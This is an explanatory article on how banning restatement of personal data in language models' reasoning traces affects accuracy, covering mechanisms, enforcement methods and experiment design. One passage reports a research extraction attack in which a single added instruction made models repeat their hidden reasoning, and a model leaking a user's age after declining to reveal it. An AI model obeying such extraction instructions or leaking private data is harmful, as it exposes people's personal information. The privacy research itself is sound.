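# Capability costs of forbidding certain content in a model's reasoning

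## What does it mean to forbid content in a model's reasoning?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often repeats parts of what the user gave them, including names, ages, passwords and medical details. Some developers and users want to forbid this repetition, but it may help the model reach the right answer, in which case a ban would make the model worse at its task.

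### How models came to reason in writing

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (A number may be one token or several.) At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on making models' reasoning more efficient, writes the probability of a whole response as a product with one factor per token:

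p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, meaning everything the model has received, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. Each token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens the model has already written. This happens through attention, in which the model weighs all the earlier tokens for each new one and draws information from those with the most weight. The context window is the maximum amount of text, prompt and response together, that the model can handle at once. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, ran their programming experiments with a window of 1,024 tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly small coding model with a window of 131,072.

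Models did badly at long addition and similar calculations when they had to produce the result in one go, so Nye and colleagues trained them to write the intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad starts with both numbers and a carry of zero. The next line drops the two digits just added and records a 6 and a carried 1, and this continues until only the answer remains. The training sums had up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models with a scratchpad did better the larger they were, while models without one failed completely. Nye and colleagues attribute this partly to the model being able to store the state of its calculation as text and "refer back to it by attending to its context".

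Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large gains without any training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution opens with "Roger started with 5 balls", which only repeats the question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM 540B model solved 17.9% when the examples showed answers alone and 56.9% when they showed the working. Wei and colleagues called the written steps a chain of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still distinguishes a scratchpad from a chain of thought. A scratchpad stores results that later steps reuse, whereas the intermediate values in a chain of thought merely follow one another.

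Developers have since produced models that write out their steps without examples to imitate. These reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, and "chain of thought" now usually means the same thing. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the tokens between the special markers that open and close the model's thinking, and counts everything after the closing marker as the main response.

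### Rules about content and rules about form

A content ban is a rule about what information may appear in the reasoning trace. For example, a clinic might use a reasoning model as an assistant, with a patient's record in its prompt: Helen Marsh, born 9 March 1958, weight 68 kg. A receptionist might ask the model to write a letter about her next appointment, or a nurse might ask for her dose of a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The clinic forbids the model from writing any of her personal details in the trace, but the final answer may still contain any details it needs.

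Most research on controlling reasoning traces has dealt with rules about form rather than content. Kwon and colleagues tested six: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, and use no commas. A model could obey most of these and still write down Marsh's name, birthday and weight. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* that earlier training and control methods for traces had targeted only length or language. A tight word limit also forces out some content, but unlike a content ban, it lets the model choose what to drop.

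A ban on information is also wider than a ban on particular strings of characters. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) describes models that received confidential records in German, French or Italian, reasoned in English, and sometimes reproduced the records in translation. This broke the confidentiality rule even though the original words never appeared. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) count a leak only when the original item reappears once a program has standardized its formatting. Under that definition, a model could describe Marsh as "a woman in her late sixties" without leaking anything. Researchers measuring how much a ban reduces capability have to decide early whether it covers paraphrases, because a model that may still paraphrase loses much less.

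The clinic's rule mostly affects restatement, which means repeating or paraphrasing part of the input in the reasoning trace. How much the rule matters should depend on the task. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task-critical data, whose value the model needs to reach the answer, from incidental data, which is in the prompt but makes no difference to the answer. For the dose, Marsh's weight is task-critical and her name is incidental. Her date of birth belongs to another group in the paper's test set, data that seems relevant but is unnecessary. For the letter, her weight is incidental. Her name has to appear in the letter, but no step of the reasoning depends on what the name is.

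### Why anyone wants a ban

Das and colleagues point out that companies log reasoning traces, show them to users, inspect them in developers' dashboards and store them in analytics systems. A clinic that guards its patient records carefully could therefore still end up with a copy of them in an unprotected log file. Ahrend and colleagues consider an attacker who can send prompts and read the output, or who later obtains stored traces. Their tests cover eleven kinds of personal data, including names and dates of birth.

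Hiding the trace from users helps, but not reliably. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) extracted traces by adding one instruction, which told the model to repeat anything in its context that began with a phrase typical of reasoning, such as "Okay,". They also saw models accidentally include reasoning in their answers. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 declined to reveal a user's age, then continued reasoning in the answer and stated the age. Checking only final answers would miss much of the exposure. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* reports that in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

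### How to enforce one

The easiest method is an instruction in the prompt. Das and colleagues told models to replace every personal detail in their reasoning with a neutral placeholder such as [PERSON] or [ID]. Their list of forbidden details includes "precise ages, or personal characteristics" and health information about an identifiable person, so it would probably cover Marsh's weight. But the compliance rate, the share of reasoning traces that obey the ban, can be very low. Most of the models that Green and colleagues tested almost never used the placeholders. Compliance can also be low for rules unrelated to privacy. When Kwon and colleagues applied rules on language, length and layout to the reasoning of six models, no model complied with more than about a quarter of the rules.

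A developer can instead edit the trace afterwards. In a procedure that Green and colleagues call RANA (reason, anonymise, answer), the model reasons freely until it is about to answer. A detector built on another model then replaces each private item with a placeholder, and the first model writes its answer from the edited trace. This guarantees a cleaner trace, within the limits of the detector, but the model can still use the forbidden text while it reasons. If it used Marsh's weight to work out her dose, the dose may well remain in the trace after her weight is removed. Ahrend and colleagues test filters that check what the model has returned, using pattern matching, trained classifiers or a second language model as judge. A filter that acts only after the model has finished its answer cannot make that answer less accurate.

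Blocking tokens during generation acts earlier. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a model's second thoughts. They collected every token in the vocabulary that contained a listed word, removed false matches by hand ("Ohio" contains "oh"), and set the scores of the remaining matches to a large negative number at every step, which left those tokens with practically no chance of being selected. This method matches strings regardless of their meaning, which makes it awkward for private data. To stop a model from writing Marsh's weight, a developer would have to block "68" everywhere, including as the result of an unrelated sum, and the model could still write "sixty-eight". If the model splits numbers into single digits, the developer would have to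 block 6 and 8 altogether or keep track of sequences.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Das and colleagues built a set of 350 medical and financial questions with answers and model reasoning that leaves out or abstracts the sensitive details. Puerto and colleagues view a content ban as one more instruction that models fail to follow while reasoning. They therefore trained models on reasoning traces that followed instructions unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein, and then tested whether the models also followed instructions about private data. Their method also switches between two sets of added weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, because the versions of a model that best followed instructions in the trace were usually not the ones that best followed them in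 the answer.

With reinforcement learning, a developer can build the ban into the reward. *PrivAct* (2026) defines a reward that is positive only if the output leaks nothing and negative, with a minimum of −1, if anything leaks, so even a very helpful answer cannot make up for a small leak. This reward depends on the final output, not the reasoning trace. Das and colleagues describe penalizing leaks during reasoning as a natural next step for their own work.

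The last method changes a model's internal activations, the values it computes on the way to choosing a token. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) recorded these activations for prompts that led to leaking traces and for prompts that did not. They averaged each group, took the difference between the averages as the direction of leaking, and shifted the activations away from it. They applied the shift once, in the final layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. A single setting controls its strength. This steering makes leaks less frequent, but it cannot rule out any particular piece of text.

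### Capability cost and the two hypotheses

The capability cost of a ban is accuracy with free reasoning minus accuracy under the ban, on the same tasks:

capability cost = accuracy (free) − accuracy (ban)

If the clinic's assistant gets 95 of 100 doses right with unrestricted reasoning and 88 right under the ban, the capability cost is 7 percentage points. The figure is negative if the ban helps. It means little without the compliance rate, since a ban that the model ignores will appear to have no capability cost. The prompt that Das and colleagues wrote lets the model politely decline when a task requires personal information. Under the definition here, such a refusal counts as a loss, because a nurse who asked for a dose would not get one.

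Published results rarely come in exactly this form. Privacy studies tend to report "utility", which Green and colleagues measure as the share of appropriate details that the model correctly passes on. Das and colleagues instead use a score out of 100 from another language model. Both measures are related to accuracy on a task like the dose calculation, but different from it.

The hypothesis under test is that restated text helps the model reach the answer, so forbidding restatement lowers accuracy. Green and colleagues lean towards this view. They describe models as treating sensitive input as "useful cognitive scaffolding", and found that anonymising the trace lowered utility in most models. The rival hypothesis is that restatement is a habit with no function. Worked solutions written by people tend to open by repeating what is given, as the one about Roger does, and a model that has learned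 from such text might repeat the givens only because the solutions did. On this view a well-made ban should barely lower accuracy, and Das and colleagues do report large reductions in leakage with minimal loss of utility.

Restatement may help the model reach its answer, or it may be just a habit. Models would restate things often in either case, so a better test is to remove the restatement and see what changes. If it helps, the clinic's ban should produce more wrong doses but leave the appointment letters about as good as before. If it is a habit, both should stay about as good as before.

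A ban on restatement removes the copy of Marsh's weight from the response, y in the formula above, but leaves the original in the prompt, x, where attention can still reach it at every step. This gives the habit hypothesis an initial advantage, because anyone who thinks restatement helps the model has to explain what a second copy adds.

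## What work can restating an input do inside a language model?

Copying Helen Marsh's weight into the reasoning trace could help a model in four ways. First, it gives the model a second reading of the weight after it has seen the question, which may come later in the prompt. Second, it puts the one relevant number next to the calculation instead of leaving it in the middle of a long record. Third, it allows more serial computation, because each token the model writes gives it another pass through its network. Fourth, the model may copy the wording of its answer from the trace rather than from the prompt. Which of these explanations is right affects when a ban does harm and what could replace the forbidden text.

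### A second reading

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a token's vector never reflects anything that comes after it.

Suppose the prompt is "Marsh weighed 71 kg in May and 68 kg in June. What is her dose at 15 mg per kg of current weight?" At the token "71", the model has processed only "Marsh weighed 71", so the vector for 71 cannot record that this measurement dates from May or that a newer one exists. The vector for 68 can draw on the May weight, but not on the word "June" or the question, which come later. The prompt doesn't specify that the latest weight counts until the word "current", near the end, when the vectors for 71 and 68 are already final. The last tokens of the prompt can still attend to both numbers,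 so no information is lost, but the computation at these few tokens has to identify the newer weight, retrieve it and start multiplying.

If the trace then opens with "Marsh weighed 71 kg in May and 68 kg in June", the same words go through the layers again, this time with the whole prompt available as context. The new vectors for the two numbers can mark 71 as out of date and 68 as the number to multiply by 15.

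Models do use a second copy of a text to interpret earlier words in light of later ones, at least when someone else supplies the copy. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) studied text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text so that a search engine can compare texts. A model gives the words "She loves summer" exactly the same vectors whether the sentence continues "but dislikes the heat" or "for the warm evenings", so averaging over all the words makes the two sentences look too similar. Springer and colleagues entered each sentence twice and used only the vectors from the second copy. To check that these vectors included information from later words, they took sentences with identical first halves and compared the second-copy vectors of those halves alone. The vectors were usually closer when the second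 halves agreed in meaning. Since the first halves were identical, the difference must have come from the later text. In a control test where the sentences differed at the start, ordinary embeddings also did well.

On a large set of standard tasks, repeating the input improved embeddings by over 9% before the researchers fine-tuned the models to produce them, but by only about 0.7% afterward. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for most of the disadvantage of processing the input only once.

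The order of question and facts matters even more for recurrent language models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) give the example of a long article about Galileo and the question of when he moved to Florence. The model has to remember only one fact from the article if the question comes first, but all of them if it comes last. Entering both article and question twice removes the problem, because the model knows what to look for the second time. This argument does not apply directly to transformers, which keep a vector for every token and so have no such memory limit. Yet the small transformers that Arora and colleagues included for comparison also did better with repeated input, by roughly nine to ten percentage points on average, on documents of up to about a thousand tokens.

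Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task around the same difficulty. A small transformer receives a list of numbers with every digit shifted by some amount and has to count the pairs that sum to zero. Only the last input token identifies the shifts, so the model can do little with the numbers as they arrive. Repeating the list after that token raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%. Some of this gain may come from having more tokens to compute with rather than from the second reading, because the comparison has no condition with the same number of meaningless tokens.

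Meaningless tokens could in principle also give a model a second reading of the input. Filler tokens are text without information about the task, such as a row of dots, inserted before the answer to give the model more processing steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that a transformer that attends only backwards can reproduce one that attends in both directions, given enough filler tokens. The construction uses one block of filler per layer, each as long as the input, and each block attends to the one before it. With 30 layers and a 40-token question, that is 1,200 filler tokens. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training finds them, and Pfau and colleagues could teach small models to use filler only with specially designed training data.

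If restatement helps because it gives the model a second reading of the input, a ban should do little harm when the question comes before the facts or when the prompt already contains everything twice. A placeholder such as [WEIGHT] should also work fairly well, because the model writes it after reading the question, and the token's vector can draw the value 68 from the prompt even though the trace never shows it. One extra copy should be enough, since every token in the second copy can already attend to the entire text. However, *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that further repeats kept helping fine-tuned models on tasks that label each word separately, which a second reading does not explain. The paper attributes these gains to additional processing per token.

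### Selection and nearness

Marsh's real record may run to thirty pages, with a dozen old weights, her height, and the weight of a newborn grandchild in a note about family history. Attention has to pick one number out of all this. It does so by giving every earlier token a score and converting the scores into weights that sum to one. If the right token scores higher than each of N other tokens by a margin m, its weight is

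weight = eᵐ / (eᵐ + N)

With a margin of 6, the right token gets about 80% of the weight among 100 others and about 4% among 10,000. The decline is less drastic in real models, which have many attention heads searching in parallel and can learn larger margins, but the problem remains. Theorists often assume attention that looks only at the highest-scoring tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a real transformer can approximate this at a fixed length, but that the approximation breaks down on longer texts.

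A model that writes "latest weight: 68 kg" has searched the thirty-page record once and has the result in a short, recent passage. The record is still in the context and still competes for attention, so the copy helps only if the model attends more to its own recent text.

Some evidence suggests that restating a question helps a model answer it. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open reasoning models began 71% to 86% of their traces on GSM8K word problems by restating the question. In one of these models, 13.7% of the trace tokens' last-layer attention went to the trace's opening passage when the answer was correct, compared with 10.4% when it was not. Attention to the original question hardly differed (5.8% and 5.5%). In one correctly solved problem, attention within the restatement concentrated on the quantities rather than the surrounding words. But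 these are correlations, and easy problems might produce both correct answers and this pattern of attention. GSM8K questions are also only a few sentences long, so the results are better evidence that restating helps by bringing information nearer than that it helps by selecting information from a long input.

For longer inputs, Hao and colleagues point to earlier findings that models underuse information in the middle. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked open models to count marked items in texts of increasing length. With its full trace, Qwen3-32B was at least 97% accurate at every length. When the researchers replaced the trace with the same amount of filler, accuracy was 97% on the shortest texts but fell to 17% on the longest. The researchers had expected almost no drop on this task. The result shows that the content of the trace matters more as the input grows,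 but counting also requires a running total, so the result does not isolate the effect of selecting relevant information. A cleaner test would have the model find a single fact and lengthen only the irrelevant text around it.

If restating helps a model select the right item from a record, forbidding it should reduce performance more when the record is longer or contains more similar items, and hardly at all for a two-sentence prompt. Repeating the whole record in the prompt should help little, because it also repeats all the wrong numbers. A short extract at the end of the prompt should help a great deal. A placeholder such as [LATEST WEIGHT] should help less than the extract but more than repeating the record, because it records which item the model chose but may leave the model to look up the value again.

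### More serial computation

Within one pass through the network, a result that the model computes in layer 10 is available only to the layers above it, so a model with a fixed number of layers, say 40, can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Suppose Marsh weighs 68 kg and her dose is 15 mg per kilogram, reduced by a quarter because of her kidneys and split into three equal parts. The steps are 15 × 68 = 1,020, then 1,020 × 0.75 = 765, then 765 ÷ 3 = 255. Once the model has written 1,020, that number enters the network again at the bottom layer, and the model can use all 40 layers for the next step. A large model may well manage three steps this easy in one pass, but longer calculations can exceed the limit.

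*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A transformer that answers immediately corresponds to a circuit whose depth, the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same however long the input becomes. With realistic rounding of its numbers, such a transformer cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer can reproduce any circuit of T gates. At each step it uses attention to fetch the two inputs of the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. The models solved this task when they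 used written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed at 20%, the level expected from guessing.

How much the written steps add depends on how their number grows with the length n of the input, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show:

- With no steps, a transformer can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, even if those circuits also contain gates that take a majority vote.
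- A number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem where it would help.
- A number proportional to n lets the model imitate any machine that reads its input symbol by symbol and keeps track of a fixed set of states.
- With a polynomial number, such as n² or n³, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

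The proofs use slightly idealised transformers, and the gap between no steps and n steps rests on a standard but unproven conjecture about circuits.

Filler tokens do not provide this benefit because the model does not choose them, so they cannot carry a result from one step to the next. They allow more calculations in parallel but not longer chains of calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal's later work shows that a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the same problems as fixed-depth circuits with majority gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that results of this kind depend on the number of layers and on numerical precision but hardly on other design choices.

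These theorems are a strong argument for letting models write out intermediate results, but a much weaker one for letting them restate the input. The number 1,020 is new when the model writes it, whereas 68 was already in the prompt and can be copied in a single pass. He and colleagues prove that if a fixed-depth computation could fill in a passage, such as a copy of the input, from the input and the rest of the trace, only the rest can lift accuracy above the limit for a single pass. They also tested replacing a model's entire trace with the question, repeated to the same length. One Qwen3-14B model solved 87% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems with its own trace, 33% with the repeated question and 34% with an empty trace. Repeating the question cannot replace the reasoning, although it may still help alongside it.

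The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a dose calculation has a fixed, small size. They also concern what some transformer could compute, and a trained model may do worse. He et al. saw this in open models, which did no better than guessing without their traces, even on problems that a single pass can solve in principle. A model can thus depend on text that its architecture does not require. Banning that text could lower accuracy for this reason alone, and only an experiment on the model would show whether it does.

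The wording of a ban determines how much serial computation it removes. If the clinic forbids only her weight, the model can still write 1,020 mg, but anyone who knows the rate of 15 mg per kilogram can divide and recover 68 kg. To prevent this, the clinic could forbid everything from which a reader could infer her weight, but that would also forbid the intermediate results, and the theorems would then apply in full.

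### A source to copy from

When a trace ends with "dose: 1,020 mg", the model only has to repeat those characters in its answer. He and colleagues found signs of this when they cut traces short and made Qwen3-32B answer immediately. Its accuracy closely followed how often the remaining part already contained the correct answer. A model might also copy prompt details that it has restated in its reasoning. When writing a letter, for example, it might take the patient's name from its own notes ("the letter is for Helen Marsh") instead of going back to the record.

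A ban would then remove the text from which the model usually copies. This might do little damage, since attention is very good at looking things up. Arora and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer of fixed size can perfectly retrieve a value from a context of any length. But training may have taught the model to copy from the trace in particular. In that case, if the trace contains the placeholder [NAME], the letter could open with "Dear [NAME]".

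If the model copies details from its trace, a ban could harm the clinic's appointment letters more than its doses, because letters have to reproduce names, dates and addresses exactly. The other explanations give little reason to expect worse letters, since Marsh's name plays no part in any step of reasoning. Copying errors would be easy to recognize because the reasoning would be sound but the answer would contain a placeholder, a misspelling or another patient's details. These errors should disappear in a multiple-choice version of the same task, where the model only has to write an option label such as B.

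### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these processes may occur in the same trace. Researchers can separate them by replacing the restatement with something that preserves only part of it. Filler keeps the extra tokens without the content, a placeholder keeps the sentence structure without the value, and repeating the input in the prompt keeps the content but moves it out of the trace, which a content ban allows. The table shows what each explanation predicts, with the habit hypothesis in the last row for comparison.

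| What restating provides | When a ban should cost most | Would filler tokens serve as well? | Would a placeholder? | Would a repeat in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second reading | The question comes after the facts | In principle, but probably only after special training | Mostly, because the model writes it with the question in view | Yes |
| Selection and nearness | The input is long and contains many similar items | No | Partly: it records the choice, but the model may have to fetch the value again | A short extract would; a full repeat would help little |
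| Serial computation | The task has many dependent steps and the ban covers intermediate results | No | Yes for values from the prompt, no for computed results | No |
| A source to copy from | The answer must reproduce exact names, numbers or dates | No | No, unless something puts the value back afterwards | Yes, if the model copies from the prompt as readily as from the trace |
| Nothing (habit) | Never | No substitute needed | No substitute needed | No substitute needed |

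## How can the cost of missing content be told from the cost of obeying a rule?

If a ban lowers the clinic's share of correct doses from 95% to 88%, the clinic might conclude that the model needed the text it could no longer write. But a drop like this can have at least four causes:

- The model loses whatever the forbidden text did for it, such as putting the right number next to the calculation.
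- The trace gets shorter, so the model has fewer tokens to compute with.
- The model spends effort on obeying. Part of the trace may deal with the rule instead of the dose.
- The enforcement method does damage of its own. Blocking tokens can disrupt unrelated sums, and fine-tuning can weaken skills that have nothing to do with the ban.

A rule about a model's reasoning can lower accuracy substantially even when it forbids no particular content. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model further reinforcement learning in which responses over about 1,000 tokens earned no reward. Its average accuracy on hard mathematics tests fell from 36.1% to 28.7%, although it could write anything within the limit. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, accuracy instead rose to 40.0%.

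### When the model mostly ignores the ban

A ban that the model rarely obeys can appear to have little effect on capability, and models obey rules less in their traces than in their answers. When Kwon and colleagues tested their rules on six models, average compliance was 15.6% in the traces and 57.3% in the main responses. Reasoning may itself make rules harder to follow. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that more than 20 models followed instructions less well when they reasoned in writing first.

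When few traces comply with a ban, overall accuracy can barely change even if those traces do much worse. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with free reasoning. Under a ban, 10% of its traces comply, and 50% of those reach the right answer. The other 90% ignore the ban and are right 80% of the time, so overall accuracy falls only to 77%.

observed accuracy = 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 80% = 77%

The experiment shows a drop of 3 points, but obeying the ban costs 30.

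Dividing the drop by the compliance rate (3 ÷ 0.10 = 30) gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that the model complies equally often on every problem and that the ban has no effect on traces that break it. Neither assumption is likely to hold for real models.

Kwon and colleagues took their questions from five sources, ranging from school-level problems to competition mathematics. Models complied more on the sources where they were more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.784. Each model's correlation is calculated from only five points. Adjusting for trace length nearly eliminates the correlation for DeepSeek-R1, but it remains at 0.79 or higher for three of the six models.

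To see how this distorts the correction, suppose half the problems in the example are easy and half are hard. The numbers are again invented.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with free reasoning | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the model always obeyed | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| True cost of obeying (points) | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Compliance rate | 18% | 2% | 10% |
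| Observed drop (points) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Dividing 1.4 by 0.10 gives a cost of 14 points, less than half the true average of 30. Nine in ten compliant traces come from easy problems, where obeying costs little. If c is the compliance rate on a problem and d is the cost of obeying on that problem, then

observed drop ÷ mean(c) = mean(d) + cov(c, d) ÷ mean(c)

The covariance, cov(c, d), is negative when the model complies most where obeying lowers accuracy least, and the correction then underestimates the loss of accuracy. Looking only at the compliant traces would be even worse. In this example, 82% of them are correct, compared with 80% under free reasoning, so the ban would seem to help.

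The error can also go the other way. Fu and colleagues found that, in four models, rules about form reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on GSM8K, their easiest set of problems, than on AIME, a difficult competition for American school students. If content bans follow this pattern, models comply most where obeying reduces accuracy most, and dividing by the compliance rate overestimates the average loss.

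The correction also overstates the loss of accuracy if the rule distracts the model even in traces that break it. If those traces were 78% accurate instead of 80%, the measured drop in the first example would be 4.8 points, and the corrected drop would be 48 points instead of 30.

Finally, some traces would satisfy a rule even if the model were never given it. Of the 52 language rules in Kwon and colleagues' test, 14 required English, which the models would probably have used anyway. Similarly, some traces written without the clinic's ban never mention a patient's weight, so they already satisfy it. Researchers should therefore also check how many traces written without a ban already satisfy it, because a ban can only affect accuracy through the traces it changes.

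Stronger enforcement avoids most of these problems by bringing compliance close to 100%, but researchers must then measure how much damage the enforcement does.

### A design with four conditions

An experiment can separate the causes by running the same model on the same problems under four conditions: free reasoning, a ban on irrelevant content, the ban being studied (the target ban), and the target ban plus enough filler tokens to restore the trace to its usual length. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that accuracy is 80%, 76%, 60% and 63%, respectively.

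| Comparison | Difference in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning minus irrelevant ban | 80 − 76 = 4 | Effort spent on obeying, plus damage from enforcement |
| Irrelevant ban minus target ban with filler | 76 − 63 = 13 | Missing content, at equal length |
| Target ban with filler minus target ban alone | 63 − 60 = 3 | Fewer tokens |
| Free reasoning minus target ban alone | 80 − 60 = 20 | The whole capability cost |

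The first three differences add up to the fourth. Without the two extra conditions, the researchers would see only the 20-point difference and might attribute all of it to missing content.

The irrelevant ban has to be as hard to obey as the target ban. For Helen Marsh's dose, the clinic could forbid her name, because traces are likely to mention it and the dose doesn't depend on it. Her telephone number would be a worse choice, since the model would hardly ever write it anyway. The two bans should use similar wording and the same enforcement method. If the researchers block the token "68" for the target ban, then for the irrelevant ban they need to block a number that appears about as often in other calculations. They should also score every trace, including those that break the ban, since leaving some out would bring back the selection problem from the table of easy and hard problems.

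Filler is the weakest part of the design. Models usually need special training to make use of it, and a long row of dots might confuse them. The condition with filler could then score lower than the target ban alone, and the difference attributed to missing content would be too large. A fifth condition, free reasoning with the same amount of filler, would show whether filler itself lowers scores. Some bans may also make traces longer, as when the model writes "the more recent of the two measurements" instead of "68 kg". In that case, the filler belongs in the irrelevant-ban condition.

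Researchers can keep the rule's wording the same and turn enforcement on and off to find out how much of the first difference comes from effort and how much from enforcement.

### What obeying costs when the model loses nothing it needs

None of the studies below ran all four conditions, but several compared free reasoning with reasoning under rules that forbid nothing the model needs. Their results suggest how large the first difference can be.

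In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) used rules that the model had already satisfied without being asked. They took problems that a model had solved, described five properties of each correct solution, such as its length or method, and added these to the prompt as requirements. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) then solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems again, but only 85.0% of the questions that require combining several facts. Most other models did worse.

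These figures overstate the effect of the rules. The model had already solved every problem, so any change to the prompt could only lower its score. Qi, Peng and colleagues therefore also paraphrased the mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with rules. Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of the paraphrased problems and 91.3% of the problems with rules, so the rules accounted for only about 4 of the nearly 9 points it lost. Across the six models tested this way, the gap between the two scores ranged from about 3 to 8 points. In a test of content bans, the prompts without a ban therefore need harmless extra text of the same length as the ban.

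Models paid more attention to the rules when they failed than when they succeeded, especially towards the end of the response. This fits the idea that obeying rules takes up capacity, but a model that is already failing might also start paying more attention to its instructions.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three rules each. The rules apply to the response, not the reasoning trace, and cover length, language, keywords, layout and fixed opening or closing phrases. One rule requires the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. All but two of the models became less accurate with the rules added. The table shows four of the models, including one of the two that improved.

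| Model | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules | Responses that obeyed every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | 64.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 36.4% | 22.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.5% | 67.6% | 15.5% |

The Llama model's accuracy fell by 23.3 points, although only 22.1% of its responses obeyed all their rules. Even if obeying had made all of those responses wrong, accuracy would have fallen by at most 22.1 points. This suggests that responses that broke a rule also got worse, whereas the simple correction for compliance assumes they did not.

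In another test, Fu and colleagues extended the reasoning trace by adding "Wait" and then repeating the rules. The share of Qwen3-32B's responses that obeyed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The interruption may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

Requiring a model to reason in a particular language restricts its trace but still lets it write down any information. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested this in eleven languages. An instruction alone often failed, so they began the trace with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the target language. The table shows the effect on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

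| Test | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| MGSM (school-level mathematics) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

On MGSM, the model already used the right language most of the time, so the lack of a drop in accuracy there is only weak evidence that switching is harmless. On AIME, accuracy fell by 8.5 points, and about half of the traces changed language. If only those traces got worse, switching lowered their accuracy by about 16 points on average.

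A likely reason is that the model has had much less practice reasoning in languages such as Swahili or Telugu than in English or Chinese. A content ban could do harm in the same way, because a trace without restatement may be unfamiliar to the model even if restatement is only a habit. Training might reduce this harm, but Qi, Chen and colleagues did not manage to remove it. They trained a smaller model on 100 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model used the requested language nearly always for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but it became less accurate. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly.

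Kwon and colleagues got a similar result when they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to follow rules in its trace. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After training on another 715 examples, compliance was 44% and accuracy 68%. Training changed the model's behaviour on every problem, so dividing the 4-point loss by the 16-point gain in compliance, which gives 25 points, is not a meaningful estimate of how much obeying lowers accuracy. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the training and test questions and to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of more general skills.

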